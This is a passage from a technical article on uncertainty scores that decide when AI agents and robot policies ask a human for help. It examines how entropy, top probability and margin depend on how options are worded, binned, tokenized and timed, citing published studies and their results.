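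Paraphrases can also lower the right option's probability much more than the softmax arithmetic predicts. In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) studied Laya-421M, a model that reads all the options together, so each option can affect how the model represents the others. In one example, a customer asks about a credit card's interest rate and annual fee. The model gave a probability of 0.911 to the right intent and 0.0295 to an irrelevant one, finding a cash machine. Adding five paraphrases of the cash-machine option lowered the right intent's probability to 0.169.

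If the logits had stayed the same and each paraphrase had matched the original, the probability would have been 0.911/(1 + 5 × 0.0295) = 0.79. Most of the fall must therefore have come from changes in the logits. Over 100 questions, adding five paraphrases of a wrong option cut accuracy from 88% to 56%. In the 32 cases that changed from right to wrong, the logit of a paraphrase exceeded that of the right answer by 1.19 on average. Lower confidence would be justified here, because the longer list of options made the model less accurate.

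Both experiments split a wrong answer into several wordings, which has little effect on a model that keeps each answer's total probability fixed. Splitting the right answer would lower such a model's confidence, because each wording could get only part of that total.

### How entropy adds up across levels of detail

The chain rule of entropy separates the effect of finer division from the original uncertainty. Let P(g) be the total probability of a coarse action g, such as replying, and let H(g) be the entropy among its versions, computed as if the agent had already chosen g. Then

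fine entropy = coarse entropy + Σ P(g)H(g).

If every action has m equally likely versions, each H(g) is ln m, and so is the second term. If the email agent can act in any of the next five minutes and has no preference among them, its entropy rises from 0.21 to 0.21 + ln 5 = 1.82 nats, its top probability drops from 0.96 to 0.19, and its margin drops to zero. This holds for both kinds of policy, because giving every action the same number of versions multiplies the softmax denominator by that number and leaves each original action's total probability unchanged.

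When only some actions are split into several versions, the increase in entropy depends on how probable those actions are. If splitting an action leaves its total probability unchanged, splitting a reply with probability 0.96 into two equally likely wordings adds 0.96 × ln 2 = 0.67 nats, while splitting spam, with probability 0.01, into ten equally likely kinds adds only 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.02 nats. An entropy threshold is therefore most sensitive to how finely the designer has divided the agent's most likely action.

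The second term can also be smaller than ln m. If the agent strongly prefers the first of the five minutes, for example, the term is small. Whether the term matters for deferral depends on whether the manager cares which version the agent picks. Uncertainty about which minute to send an email is harmless, but the agent should not ignore uncertainty about which of five bank accounts to pay just because all five count as "pay the invoice".

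### Competition between wordings

A language model divides its probability over every string it could write, but a list of options usually includes only one string for each action. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. Of the listed answers, only "whirlpool bath" makes sense. But the model is more likely to write "bathtub", which is not on the list, and "bathtub" takes probability away from "whirlpool bath". A wrong answer in common wording can then get a higher probability than the right one. For example, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "Canada" the higher probability if the list has "U.S. of A." instead of "USA".

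Their correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so the division largely cancels the effect of its rarity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "puddle" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.0001 after the neutral phrase, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.001 and 0.00001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but the correction ranks "whirlpool bath" higher because the question makes it 100 times as likely, compared with 20 times for "puddle".

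With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions. On another science set, ARC Easy, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

The corrected score is also unsuitable for a fixed threshold. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that these ratios can exceed 1 and that turning them into probabilities would require a sum over all possible strings. The correction can change which answer ranks first, but a ratio of 100 does not measure how often that answer is right.

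Wiegreffe and colleagues also found a way to calculate an upper bound on this competition. If the listed answers have a total probability of 0.90, synonyms outside the list can have taken at most 0.10. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if all the remaining probability belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total only 0.45, so competition cannot have changed the model's choice.

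This reasoning shows only that the probability of some kind of bath is between 0.55 and 0.65, and a deferral threshold needs a tighter limit. Suppose an action on the menu has a probability of 0.90 and strings outside the menu have a total of 0.07. Some or all of those strings could describe the same act, so the act's probability could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.97, and we can't tell whether it passes a threshold of 0.95.

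One remedy is to show the model the list, so that it uses the listed wordings. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a prompt with lettered answers and one worked example brought the total probability of the listed answers close to 100% for all six models, but accuracy did not reliably rise with this total. Across prompts with different numbers of examples, the rank correlation between the two was 1.00 on all three question sets for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, but between −0.50 and −0.88 for curie, a smaller GPT-3 model without that training.

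On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, showing models the list of answers without the question raised the total probability of those answers from 0 to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the total by only about 3 more points but raised accuracy by about 12. This suggests that the total mostly measures whether the model has understood which strings count as answers. Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models, which did best when they could see the list. These models are several years old, but current agents that choose from a visible menu are closer to the case of a strong model that can see the list.

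### Cutting a movement into bins

A robot's movement varies continuously, so a policy that outputs probabilities over a finite menu has to cut the range of movement into bins. Let f(x) be the probability density of a movement x, and let Δ be the width of each bin. A narrow bin around x has a probability of about f(x)Δ. Putting this into the entropy formula gives

H ≈ −Σ f(x)Δ ln(f(x)Δ) = −Σ f(x)Δ ln f(x) − ln Δ,

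where the last step uses the fact that the probabilities f(x)Δ sum to 1. As the bins get narrower, the remaining sum approaches the integral h = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx, known as differential entropy. Therefore

H ≈ h − ln Δ.

The first term describes the movement, and the second describes only the designer's choice of bins. Halving the bin width adds ln 2 to the entropy, consistent with the chain rule when every bin splits into two almost equally likely halves.

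A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has differential entropy h = ½ ln(2πeσ²). Suppose the robot can move between −1 and 1 and the policy's distribution is Gaussian with σ = 0.05, so h = −1.58 nats. The values in the table are for a distribution centred on the middle of a bin.

| Bins | Bin width | Top probability | Top-two margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.89 |
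| 256 | 0.0078 | 0.06 | 0.0008 | 3.28 |
| 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 4.66 |

In all three rows, a movement drawn from this distribution has a 0.95 probability of landing within 0.1 of the centre. If the task tolerates an error of 0.1, the robot is just as reliable with more bins, but all three confidence scores are much worse.

By the same arithmetic, if a developer quadruples the number of bins without changing the entropy threshold, σ must be four times smaller before the robot can act. With a threshold of 2 nats, the robot acts when σ is below about 0.056 with 64 bins, 0.014 with 256 bins, and 0.0035 with 1,024 bins.

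The position of the bin edges also matters, especially for precise movements, where the bins are too wide for the approximation to hold. With 256 bins and σ = 0.001, a movement centred in a bin has a top probability of almost 1, while one centred on the edge between two bins gives each about 0.5. A robot with a threshold of 0.95 would act in the first case and ask a human in the second, although the two movements are equally precise and their centres differ by only 0.004.

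### Changing the units

A policy can avoid bins by outputting a density directly, for instance as the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. The density's differential entropy, h, then depends on the units of the action instead of the bins. Multiplying every movement by a constant c makes the density c times as wide and adds ln c to h. If the Gaussian above describes a movement in metres, h is −1.58 nats, but in centimetres it is −1.58 + ln 100 = 3.03 nats. Switching a joint angle from radians to degrees adds 4.05 nats.

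The height of the density also depends on the units. The Gaussian's peak density is 7.98 per metre or 0.0798 per centimetre, and neither number is a probability that a designer could compare with 0.95. With bins, the change of units cancels because ln Δ grows by the same ln c.

Units also explain why the entropy target failed in Mohammadpour and colleagues' movement tasks. Rescaling the actions from the range [−0.1, 0.1] to [−1, 1] would raise the maximum entropy to ln 2 = 0.69 per dimension and make the target of −1 reachable.

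### Action tokens in robot models

Some vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, use bins this way. They output each movement as a series of tokens, one per dimension, and each token stands for a bin. *AWARE* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 256 bins for each of seven dimensions: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It divides each token's entropy by ln 256, which keeps the result between 0 and 1 but only partly offsets the effect of the bin count. It also cites earlier work by Karli and others that uses token entropy to trigger human intervention.

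Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, compute top probability, margin and entropy for each action token and average them over the tokens of a movement. They also compute DeepGini, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. DeepGini is no less sensitive to the number of bins. For the Gaussian above, it rises from 0.82 with 64 bins to 0.96 with 256 and 0.99 with 1,024.

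These scores can still be informative while the bins stay the same. Valle and colleagues had experts rate the quality of 908 successful robot runs, and several of their eight uncertainty measures correlated moderately to strongly with the ratings, though four of the eight track unsteady movement instead of token probabilities. Such a correlation does not give developers a threshold they could reuse for a model with different bins.

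The Gaussian is a model of what such a policy might learn. A network trained on bins as separate categories isn't built to treat neighbouring bins as similar, and it may concentrate its probability on a few values that were common in its training data. If it does learn a Gaussian spread, a top probability of 0.95 requires a very small σ. With 256 bins evenly covering −1 to 1, σ has to be below 0.002, a thousandth of the range, even when the movement is centred in its bin. With 1,024 bins, it has to be below 0.0005.

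## Longer action descriptions and more frequent decisions

An action can also be divided into a sequence of tokens. OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, writes each robot movement as seven tokens, and a language model may need from one to several dozen tokens to write a command. The policy gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole command is the product of these probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token command has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token command has a probability of 0.12.

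The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the policy writes that exact string. Whether it also measures acceptability depends on what the string is for. If the 20 tokens are the digits of an account number, only one string is acceptable, and a calibrated policy will get at least one digit wrong 88% of the time. If they are a polite reply to the supplier, most of the remaining 88% of the probability may be on replies the manager would like just as well.

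### Sums, averages and maximums

Researchers often work with a token's surprisal, −ln p, which is 0.105 nats when p = 0.9. Adding surprisals is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Averaging the surprisals instead removes the direct effect of length. exp(−average) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and exp(average) is the perplexity. The maximum surprisal scores a command by its least probable token. The table converts each score back to a probability.

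| Command | Sum (product) | Average (geometric mean) | Maximum (lowest probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 tokens at 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 token at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The same token and 19 formatting tokens at 1 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 19 tokens at 0.999 and one at 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The sum penalizes long replies whose wording doesn't matter, while the average raises the score when predictable text is added. If a developer changes the agent's output from a single letter to a structured tool call with 19 predictable brackets, quotation marks and field names, the average rises from 0.60 to 0.97, past a threshold of 0.95, though the decision is just as doubtful as before. The maximum is unaffected by this padding, but it gives a 20-digit account number the same score as a single digit.

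In the last row, all three scores are the same whether the doubtful token is a choice between "Hi" and "Hello" or between two digits of an account number.

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that normalizing for length can introduce a new bias. Normalizing can also discard useful information. *TokUR* (2025) tested scores for detecting wrong solutions on three sets of mathematics problems, and normalization lowered the AUROC of both sequence likelihood and the paper's own method. Length alone was a competitive score when shorter solutions were counted as more trustworthy. Shorter solutions may be more trustworthy in mathematics, but a long supplier name doesn't make a command riskier.

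### Uncertainty in the action and in the reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so a developer must also decide which tokens to score. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) compared the reasoning and action stages in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent reasoned in one call to the model and copied out one of the available commands in a second. GPT-5.2 judged 1,555 of the agent's 2,411 steps useful and the other 856 unhelpful, for example because the agent was stuck in a loop.

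| Score | AUROC on the action | AUROC on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Average surprisal | 0.684 | 0.616 |
| Total surprisal | 0.704 | 0.682 |

Uncertainty about the action predicted errors better than uncertainty about the reasoning on all three scores. One likely reason is that the agent had to copy a listed command, whereas it could phrase its reasoning in many ways. The difference nearly disappears for total surprisal, the only one of the three scores that increases with length, so longer reasoning may itself have predicted errors. When computed on the action, all three scores also did better than 12 alternatives based on repeated samples, the best of which reached an AUROC of 0.671. An AUROC of 0.71 is still modest, and the labels are another model's judgments of whether a step was useful.

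To score a whole task, a developer must combine probabilities across turns as well as tokens. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested several rules for doing this with five language models on four sets of tool-use tasks. On customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, averaging the command probability over all turns, instead of using only the first turn's, raised Qwen3.5-9B's AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 but lowered gpt-4o-mini's from 0.61 to 0.38. The study's confidence intervals were often wide, but a rule that helps one model can evidently hurt another on the same tasks.

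### One token for each axis

If a robot movement takes seven tokens, each with probability 0.9, the product is 0.48. A single irrelevant axis can lower the product just as much. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti et al., 2026) describes a robot arm moving with nothing in its gripper, so it doesn't matter whether the gripper is open or closed. If demonstrators opened and closed it at random, a policy trained on their demonstrations will give each option about 0.5. With the other six tokens at 0.97, the product is then 0.42 and the lowest probability is 0.5, although the movement is fine. The arithmetic mean is 0.90, but the same probabilities would also average 0.90 if the robot were about to grasp a glass and the gripper mattered a great deal.

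Zollo and Zemel (*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025) compared ways of combining token probabilities into a confidence score for four robot models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They took the score before the first movement and measured its calibration error against whether the whole task succeeded. The last column gives each model's failure rate, averaged over the same four groups of tasks.

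| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Highest | Lowest | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORA | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| MolmoAct | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| UniVLA | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| OpenVLA | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

A different rule is best for each model. The highest token probability has a calibration error close to the failure rate for every model, which is what a score of nearly 1 on every trial would produce. UniVLA succeeds 96% of the time, so a score that is always near 1 is almost calibrated for that model, but it is useless for deciding when to ask a human.

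In the models with a separate output for each axis, calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between axes. Fitting a separate correction curve to each axis reduced the overall error by almost 20% in some cases, compared with one curve for the combined score.

### Why the best action's lead shrinks with the time step

A designer can also divide behaviour into shorter steps, for example by letting a robot choose a movement 50 times a second instead of once. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proves that the differences in value between actions shrink in proportion to the time step.

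Let δt be the time between decisions, r(s, a) the reward per second for action a in state s, and F(s, a) the rate at which the action changes the state. V(s) is the expected reward from state s onwards, and γ is the discount on rewards one second later. As before, Q is the expected reward from an action, including what follows it. For a state described by one number, the argument runs as follows:

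1. The agent holds action a for a time δt and then continues from the new state s′, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a)δt + γ^δt V(s′).
2. Over a short step, s′ ≈ s + F(s, a)δt. If V is smooth, V(s′) ≈ V(s) + V′(s)F(s, a)δt.
3. Since γ^δt ≈ 1 + δt ln γ, this gives Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δt[r(s, a) + V′(s)F(s, a) + V(s) ln γ].
4. Subtracting the same expression for another action b removes the terms they share:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ≈ δt[r(s, a) − r(s, b) + V′(s)(F(s, a) − F(s, b))].

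Suppose a softmax policy with temperature τ makes one decision per second between two actions, and the better action's value is higher by 3τ. The policy chooses that action with probability 0.95. If the value difference shrinks in proportion to the time step, the probability falls to 0.57 at ten decisions per second and 0.51 at fifty. In a robot, the value difference that Paul suggested as a confidence score would shrink in the same way.

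Some of this loss of confidence is reasonable, because a robot can correct a wrong choice a fiftieth of a second later. Under the cost rule, a mistake that has a cost of 20 when it lasts a second has a cost of only 0.4 when it lasts a fiftieth of a second. That is less than the cost of asking, so the robot should never ask about a single step, whereas a threshold fixed at 0.95 would make it ask at every step. But a robot that repeats the same mistake 50 times incurs the full cost of 20, so the decision to ask has to cover a longer stretch of behaviour.

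The proof assumes that a brief action has a small effect. Emailing an invoice takes full effect at once, so the difference in value between sending the right invoice and the wrong one doesn't shrink as decisions become more frequent. The result also concerns estimated values, so a policy that only imitates demonstrations won't necessarily lose confidence in the same way.

Tallec and colleagues correct the effect by dividing the advantage by the time step. They prove that the rescaled advantage, A = (Q − V)/δt, approaches a limit that still distinguishes between actions, and they train a network to estimate V and A separately. In their experiments, standard methods that learn Q broke down at short time steps because estimation errors became larger than the differences between actions. The corrected method was much more stable. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement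 Learning* (2024) found the same breakdown in methods that predict the whole distribution of future rewards instead of its average, and developed a similar correction.

### How false alarms add up

More frequent decisions also give a monitor more opportunities to interrupt unnecessarily. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 1% of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 39% for a 50-step task and 87% for a 200-step task. Limiting false alarms to 5% of 200-step tasks would require a rate of no more than about one per 3,900 steps.

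Real steps are not independent, and alarms tend to come in runs. If 1% of steps raise an alarm, but each block of ten steps raises alarms either throughout or not at all, only 18% of 200-step tasks contain an alarm. A robot that checks itself four times as often will therefore interrupt more tasks, but the increase will usually be smaller than it would be if steps were independent.

Correlation has the same effect on the chance of success. Suppose each of 50 steps is right with probability 0.99. The whole task succeeds 61% of the time if errors are independent, 99% if they all fall in the same 1% of tasks, and 50% if no task contains more than one error. A confidence score of 0.99 per step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases. Lin and colleagues also give a counterexample showing that calibrated step scores do not guarantee a calibrated forecast for the task, and they found correlated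 errors in real agent runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a run also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages.

Zollo and Zemel found a similar pattern in robots. Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or worsened. After a robot has knocked over a bottle, its policy can assign high confidence to the next movement even though the task can no longer succeed.

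### Calibrating over whole episodes

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore train a separate network to forecast, at every step, whether the whole episode will succeed. It can work from the policy's action probabilities alone. The training uses temporal differences, a standard technique in reinforcement learning:

1. The researchers run the policy many times and record its action probabilities and whether each episode succeeded.
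2. At the last step, they train the network's forecast towards the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. At every earlier step, they train it towards the network's own forecast one step later. If the forecast drops from 0.6 to 0.3 when the gripper slips, the earlier 0.6 moves towards 0.3.

They measure errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, and prove that the forecast with the lowest expected score is the policy's value function. The table gives results on tasks left out of the forecasting network's training. Each cell shows the Brier score, where lower is better, followed by the AUROC.

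| Robot model and setting | Average token probability | Network trained directly on outcomes | Network trained by temporal differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.364 / 0.48 | 0.206 / 0.72 | 0.197 / 0.73 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.282 / 0.48 | 0.344 / 0.67 | 0.192 / 0.73 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.532 / 0.40 | 0.152 / 0.54 | 0.107 / 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.294 / 0.48 | 0.243 / 0.53 | 0.228 / 0.57 |

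The raw averages rank episodes no better than chance, but the same probabilities become informative once a network learns how they relate to success. For OpenVLA on LIBERO, nearly all of the gain comes from training on outcomes, while temporal differences matter much more for UniVLA. On the Franka arm, the forecasts are still poor. Half of those episodes succeeded, so always forecasting 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25.

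To limit accumulated false alarms, the researchers set a different alarm threshold for each time step, using successful episodes held out of training. If new episodes resemble these, a chosen share of the successful ones, such as 95%, will finish without an alarm. KnowNo, a method for robot planners that ask for help, also calibrates over whole sequences.

The forecasts do not carry over to a different robot. When the researchers applied the network trained on LIBERO to the WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.54, and its Brier score of 0.413 was worse than that of a constant forecast of 0.5.

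### Giving more weight to critical moments

Averaging over an episode can hide a brief period of doubt. If a robot's entropy is 1 nat for 290 steps and 3 nats for the ten steps in which it misses its grasp, the average is only 1.07. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the "Averaging Trap" in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, OpenVLA's average token entropy predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.468.

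Taking the highest entropy did even worse, because successful runs also contain short, harmless spikes. Tang and colleagues instead average entropy over a sliding window and take the highest average. Windows of 50 to 90 steps, or about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, worked best. With a 70-step window, the AUROC rose to 0.699. Giving more weight to an axis whenever its movement reversed direction raised it to 0.738, and learning a separate weight for each axis raised it to 0.838. The gripper received the maximum weight in all four groups of tasks. Many failures happen when the robot grasps or releases something, though the gripper may be irrelevant while the arm moves empty.

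Part of the improvement could come from episode length. In LIBERO, successful runs end early and failed runs continue to the time limit, so failed runs have more windows to take a maximum over. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues avoid this by cutting every run of a task to the length of the shortest one when they compute AUROC. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, since the plain maximum would benefit from it too.

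The window size and weights carried over well between groups of tasks. Settings tuned on one group gave AUROCs of 0.715 to 0.819 on the other three, compared with 0.468 to 0.641 for the plain average. Thresholds were less reliable. On tasks that required the robot to pick out a particular object, the full method raised the AUROC from 0.542 to 0.793, but accuracy at a threshold chosen on the training half fell from 74.4% to 69.2%.

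## Several good actions in the same situation

Confidence also falls when the manager would approve several different actions on the menu, such as answering the supplier and forwarding the message to accounts. Merging synonyms doesn't help here because these are separate acts, not two wordings of one.

### The same error rate at different scores

Suppose m actions are equally good. The policy divides a total probability of 1 − e equally among them and leaves e for the unacceptable actions. As long as no unacceptable action has a larger share, the top probability is

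(1 − e)/m.

By the chain rule, the entropy is the sum of three terms: the entropy of the split between good and bad, (1 − e) ln m for the choice among good actions, and e times the entropy among bad ones. None of these can be negative, so

H ≥ (1 − e) ln m.

An agent that samples its action from this policy errs with probability e, whatever the value of m. The table uses e = 0.04, divided among three unacceptable actions as in the email menu.

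| Good actions (m) | Top probability | Top-two margin | Entropy (nats) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0 | 1.54 | 0.04 |

A lower threshold doesn't solve the problem. Setting it at 0.48 would let the agent act in the second row, but also when a single good action has probability 0.48 and mistakes have the other 0.52. Multiplying the top probability by m would recover 1 − e, but the agent would need to know how many of its options are acceptable, which is most of what it would ask the manager.

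The top probability falls most when the good actions share the probability equally. If the policy instead gives one of two good actions 0.90 of the 0.96 and the other 0.06, the top probability falls only to 0.90.

### Questions with one to six right answers

MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 questions by Wang and colleagues, measures how large this effect is in practice. It covers six subjects (awards, political offices, regions, numbers, rivers and languages), with 500 questions per subject for each number of right answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two years, and a wider range of years admits more right answers. Questions about rivers and languages instead combine several items, for example by asking for a country through which any of three rivers flows. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 70B.

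| Right answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Semantic-entropy confidence | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Perplexity-based confidence | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Confidence the model states | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

The semantic-entropy row is exp(−H), where H is the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. This value falls by 15.6 points even though different wordings of the same answer are grouped together. Probability starts to split at the first token, whose entropy rises from 1.22 to 1.68, because "Martin" and "Frederick" can each begin a prizewinner's name.

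Agreement still fell much less than in the formula's worst case. It would have dropped to about 10% if the model had divided its right answers evenly among all six. Evidently, the model either can't produce all six or produces some more often than others.

This may explain why the effect was stronger in larger models. Agreement fell by 15.4 points in Llama 3.1 70B but only 5.6 in the 8B version, and by 17.5 points in GPT-4o but only 3.6 in GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues found that larger models gave substantial probability to more distinct answers. Size isn't the only factor, since the much larger DeepSeek-V3 fell by 7.9 points. But if a developer upgrades an agent's model and keeps the old threshold, the agent could make fewer mistakes and still ask more questions.

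*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) supports this result with a different design. It uses 539 questions in matched versions, one with a single right answer and one with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." It tests how well 16 uncertainty scores rank right answers above wrong ones on five models, where 0 is random order and 1 is perfect. Average results fell for all 16 scores when there were several right answers, although accuracy was similar. Sequence probability dropped from 0.58 to 0.42, semantic entropy from 0.59 to 0.43, and the models' stated confidence from 0.61 to 0.26. In two of the models, however, a minority of the scores improved slightly.

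### Adding up several probable answers

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Semantic Confidence Aggregation, which counts all the answers a model considers probable instead of only the leading one:

1. Sample 20 answers and group those with the same meaning.
2. Give each group the sum of its answers' sequence probabilities.
3. Drop groups whose sum is below a cutoff, and add up the rest.

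The cutoff turned out to be almost unnecessary. Without it, the method adds the probabilities of all 20 samples, and the grouping doesn't matter either.

On the full mixture of questions, this score gave Llama 3.1 70B an AUROC of 76.7%, compared with 75.3% for agreement and 72.5% for semantic entropy. It did best on that mixture for five of the six models tested. For the sixth, Qwen2.5-32B, asking the model whether its answer was true worked better. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, which have single answers, agreement scored 78.0% and this score 75.6%.

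Most of the gain seems to come from the token probabilities rather than from adding up answers. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that ignores token probabilities and adds the share of samples in each large group. This counts several answers together more directly, but its AUROC of 73.0% was lower than that of plain agreement. A version that rescaled the group probabilities to sum to 1 reached only 70.5%.

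The score still depends on the number of good answers. An answer with probability p appears about 20p times in 20 samples and adds p to the score each time, so it contributes about 20p². If each answer has only one wording, the examples in the first table have expected scores of 18.4 for one good action, 9.2 for two and 4.6 for four. The score halves whenever m doubles, just as the top probability does. A developer could use the score to rank questions, but a fixed threshold on it would have the same problem as one on the top probability.

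Counting each distinct answer only once would remove this dependence, but the total would then approach 1 for any question with a few probable answers, right or wrong. This is the main way aggregation can fail. If a model wrongly treats three nominees as winners of a prize, their probabilities add up just like those of three real winners. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agreement between samples has a similar limit, because samples can share a misconception.

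### Forks in a robot's path

Robots have the same problem whenever a task can be done in several ways. A common way to estimate confidence is to train several policies on different samples of the demonstrations and measure how much their proposed movements vary. Suppose a robot approaches an obstacle and five such policies each propose a turn, from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right). If three propose −1 and two propose +1, the variance is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, although either turn would be safe. The average proposal, −0.2, would steer the robot almost straight into the obstacle.

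Variance can even rank a policy with two sharp peaks at a fork as less certain than one that chooses any turn between −1 and 1 with equal probability, which has a variance of 0.33. Entropy ranks them in the opposite order, which is more sensible. With 64 bins, the two peaks have an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69 nats, while the uniform distribution has ln 64 = 4.16 nats.

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, avoid comparing movements with each other. Their robot uses a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a sequence of movements remains. An expert takes over when the robot is uncertain, and the expert's actions become new training data. To decide when to ask, the robot checks its own plan:

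1. It generates a plan, adds known amounts of noise to it, and measures the network's error in recovering what it was trained to predict. This is the diffusion loss, averaged over 512 combinations of noise and noise level.
2. It compares the loss with those for the training demonstrations.
3. It asks for help if the loss exceeds a chosen quantile of the training losses, usually the 99th percentile, for one or two steps in a row.

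A left turn and a right turn can both have a low loss if the network learned both from demonstrations. The score measures whether the plan resembles the training data, so it doesn't depend directly on the number of alternatives. However, a plan can resemble the training data and still be wrong for the current user.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks with policies that succeeded about half the time. Each cell shows the share of failing episodes in which the robot asked for help, followed by the share of successful episodes in which it did not ask.

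| Task | Diffusion loss | Disagreement among five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.31 |
| Pushing, one expert | 0.83 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.11 |
| Pushing, two experts | 1.00 / 0.52 | 0.29 / 0.90 |
| Plugging in a charger | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.27 |

The two pushing tasks differ mainly in the demonstrations. A single expert always rotated the object anticlockwise, while the second of the two experts rotated it clockwise. One would expect the added fork to cause more unnecessary questions, but the policies that disagreed instead missed 71% of failures. Lee and colleagues suggest that the opposing demonstrations raised the variance in the training data. The threshold came from that data, so it rose too, and real trouble no longer stood out. A fork can therefore cause too many questions if developers set the threshold elsewhere, or too few if they set it on data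 full of forks. (The two tasks also used different quantiles and waiting times, which may account for part of the change.)

Better-timed questions also produced better training data. With the same number of demonstrations, the final image-based policy succeeded in 84% of charger trials, compared with 37% for the method based on disagreement. In the two-expert pushing task, the success rates were 79% and 59%.

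Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measure the spread of the policy's action distribution with entropy instead of variance. They sample a batch of planned movement sequences and sum the binned entropy at each future time step. Across five tasks, this score had an average balanced accuracy of 0.74, where balanced accuracy is the mean of the shares of failures and successes identified correctly. A method that compares overlapping parts of successive plans averaged 0.68. It works less well when the robot has just chosen between two modes, but it beat entropy on pushing a chair, 0.88 to 0.80. Combining entropy with a detector of unfamiliar observations, and raising an alarm only when both exceeded their thresholds, raised average balanced accuracy to 0.78.

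A fork affects entropy less than variance, because variance depends mostly on the distance between modes and entropy does not. Two sharp modes still have ln 2 more entropy than one, and eight have ln 8 = 2.08 more.

### When only the person can choose

A policy can have several modes even when only one of them is correct. Suppose a robot must put a part in the red or the blue bin, depending on the part's colour, but has no camera. Its policy gives each bin a probability of 0.5, just as another policy might give 0.5 to each side of an obstacle when the robot can pass on either side. Both ways past the obstacle are acceptable with probability 1, so their acceptability probabilities sum to 2, whereas each bin is acceptable with probability 0.5, so theirs sum to 1. Because the choice probabilities are identical, a score computed from them alone can't make the robot ask for help with the bins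 but act on its own at the obstacle.

Asking can be worthwhile even when both actions are acceptable. If a customer would accept either a refund or a replacement, but the less preferred one costs d more, an agent choosing at random loses d/2 on average. It should ask when d/2 is greater than the cost of asking, c.

Hagenow and Shah (2025), in *REALM*, designed a method for cases in which the person's choice matters. It estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each kind of help, and then weighs that against the effort required. From 50 sampled plans, it computes the differential entropy that would be left in four cases:

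- With no help, the entropy is that of the sampled plans.
- If the person picks from a short list, the method sorts the plans into that many clusters and averages the entropy within them, weighted by cluster size.
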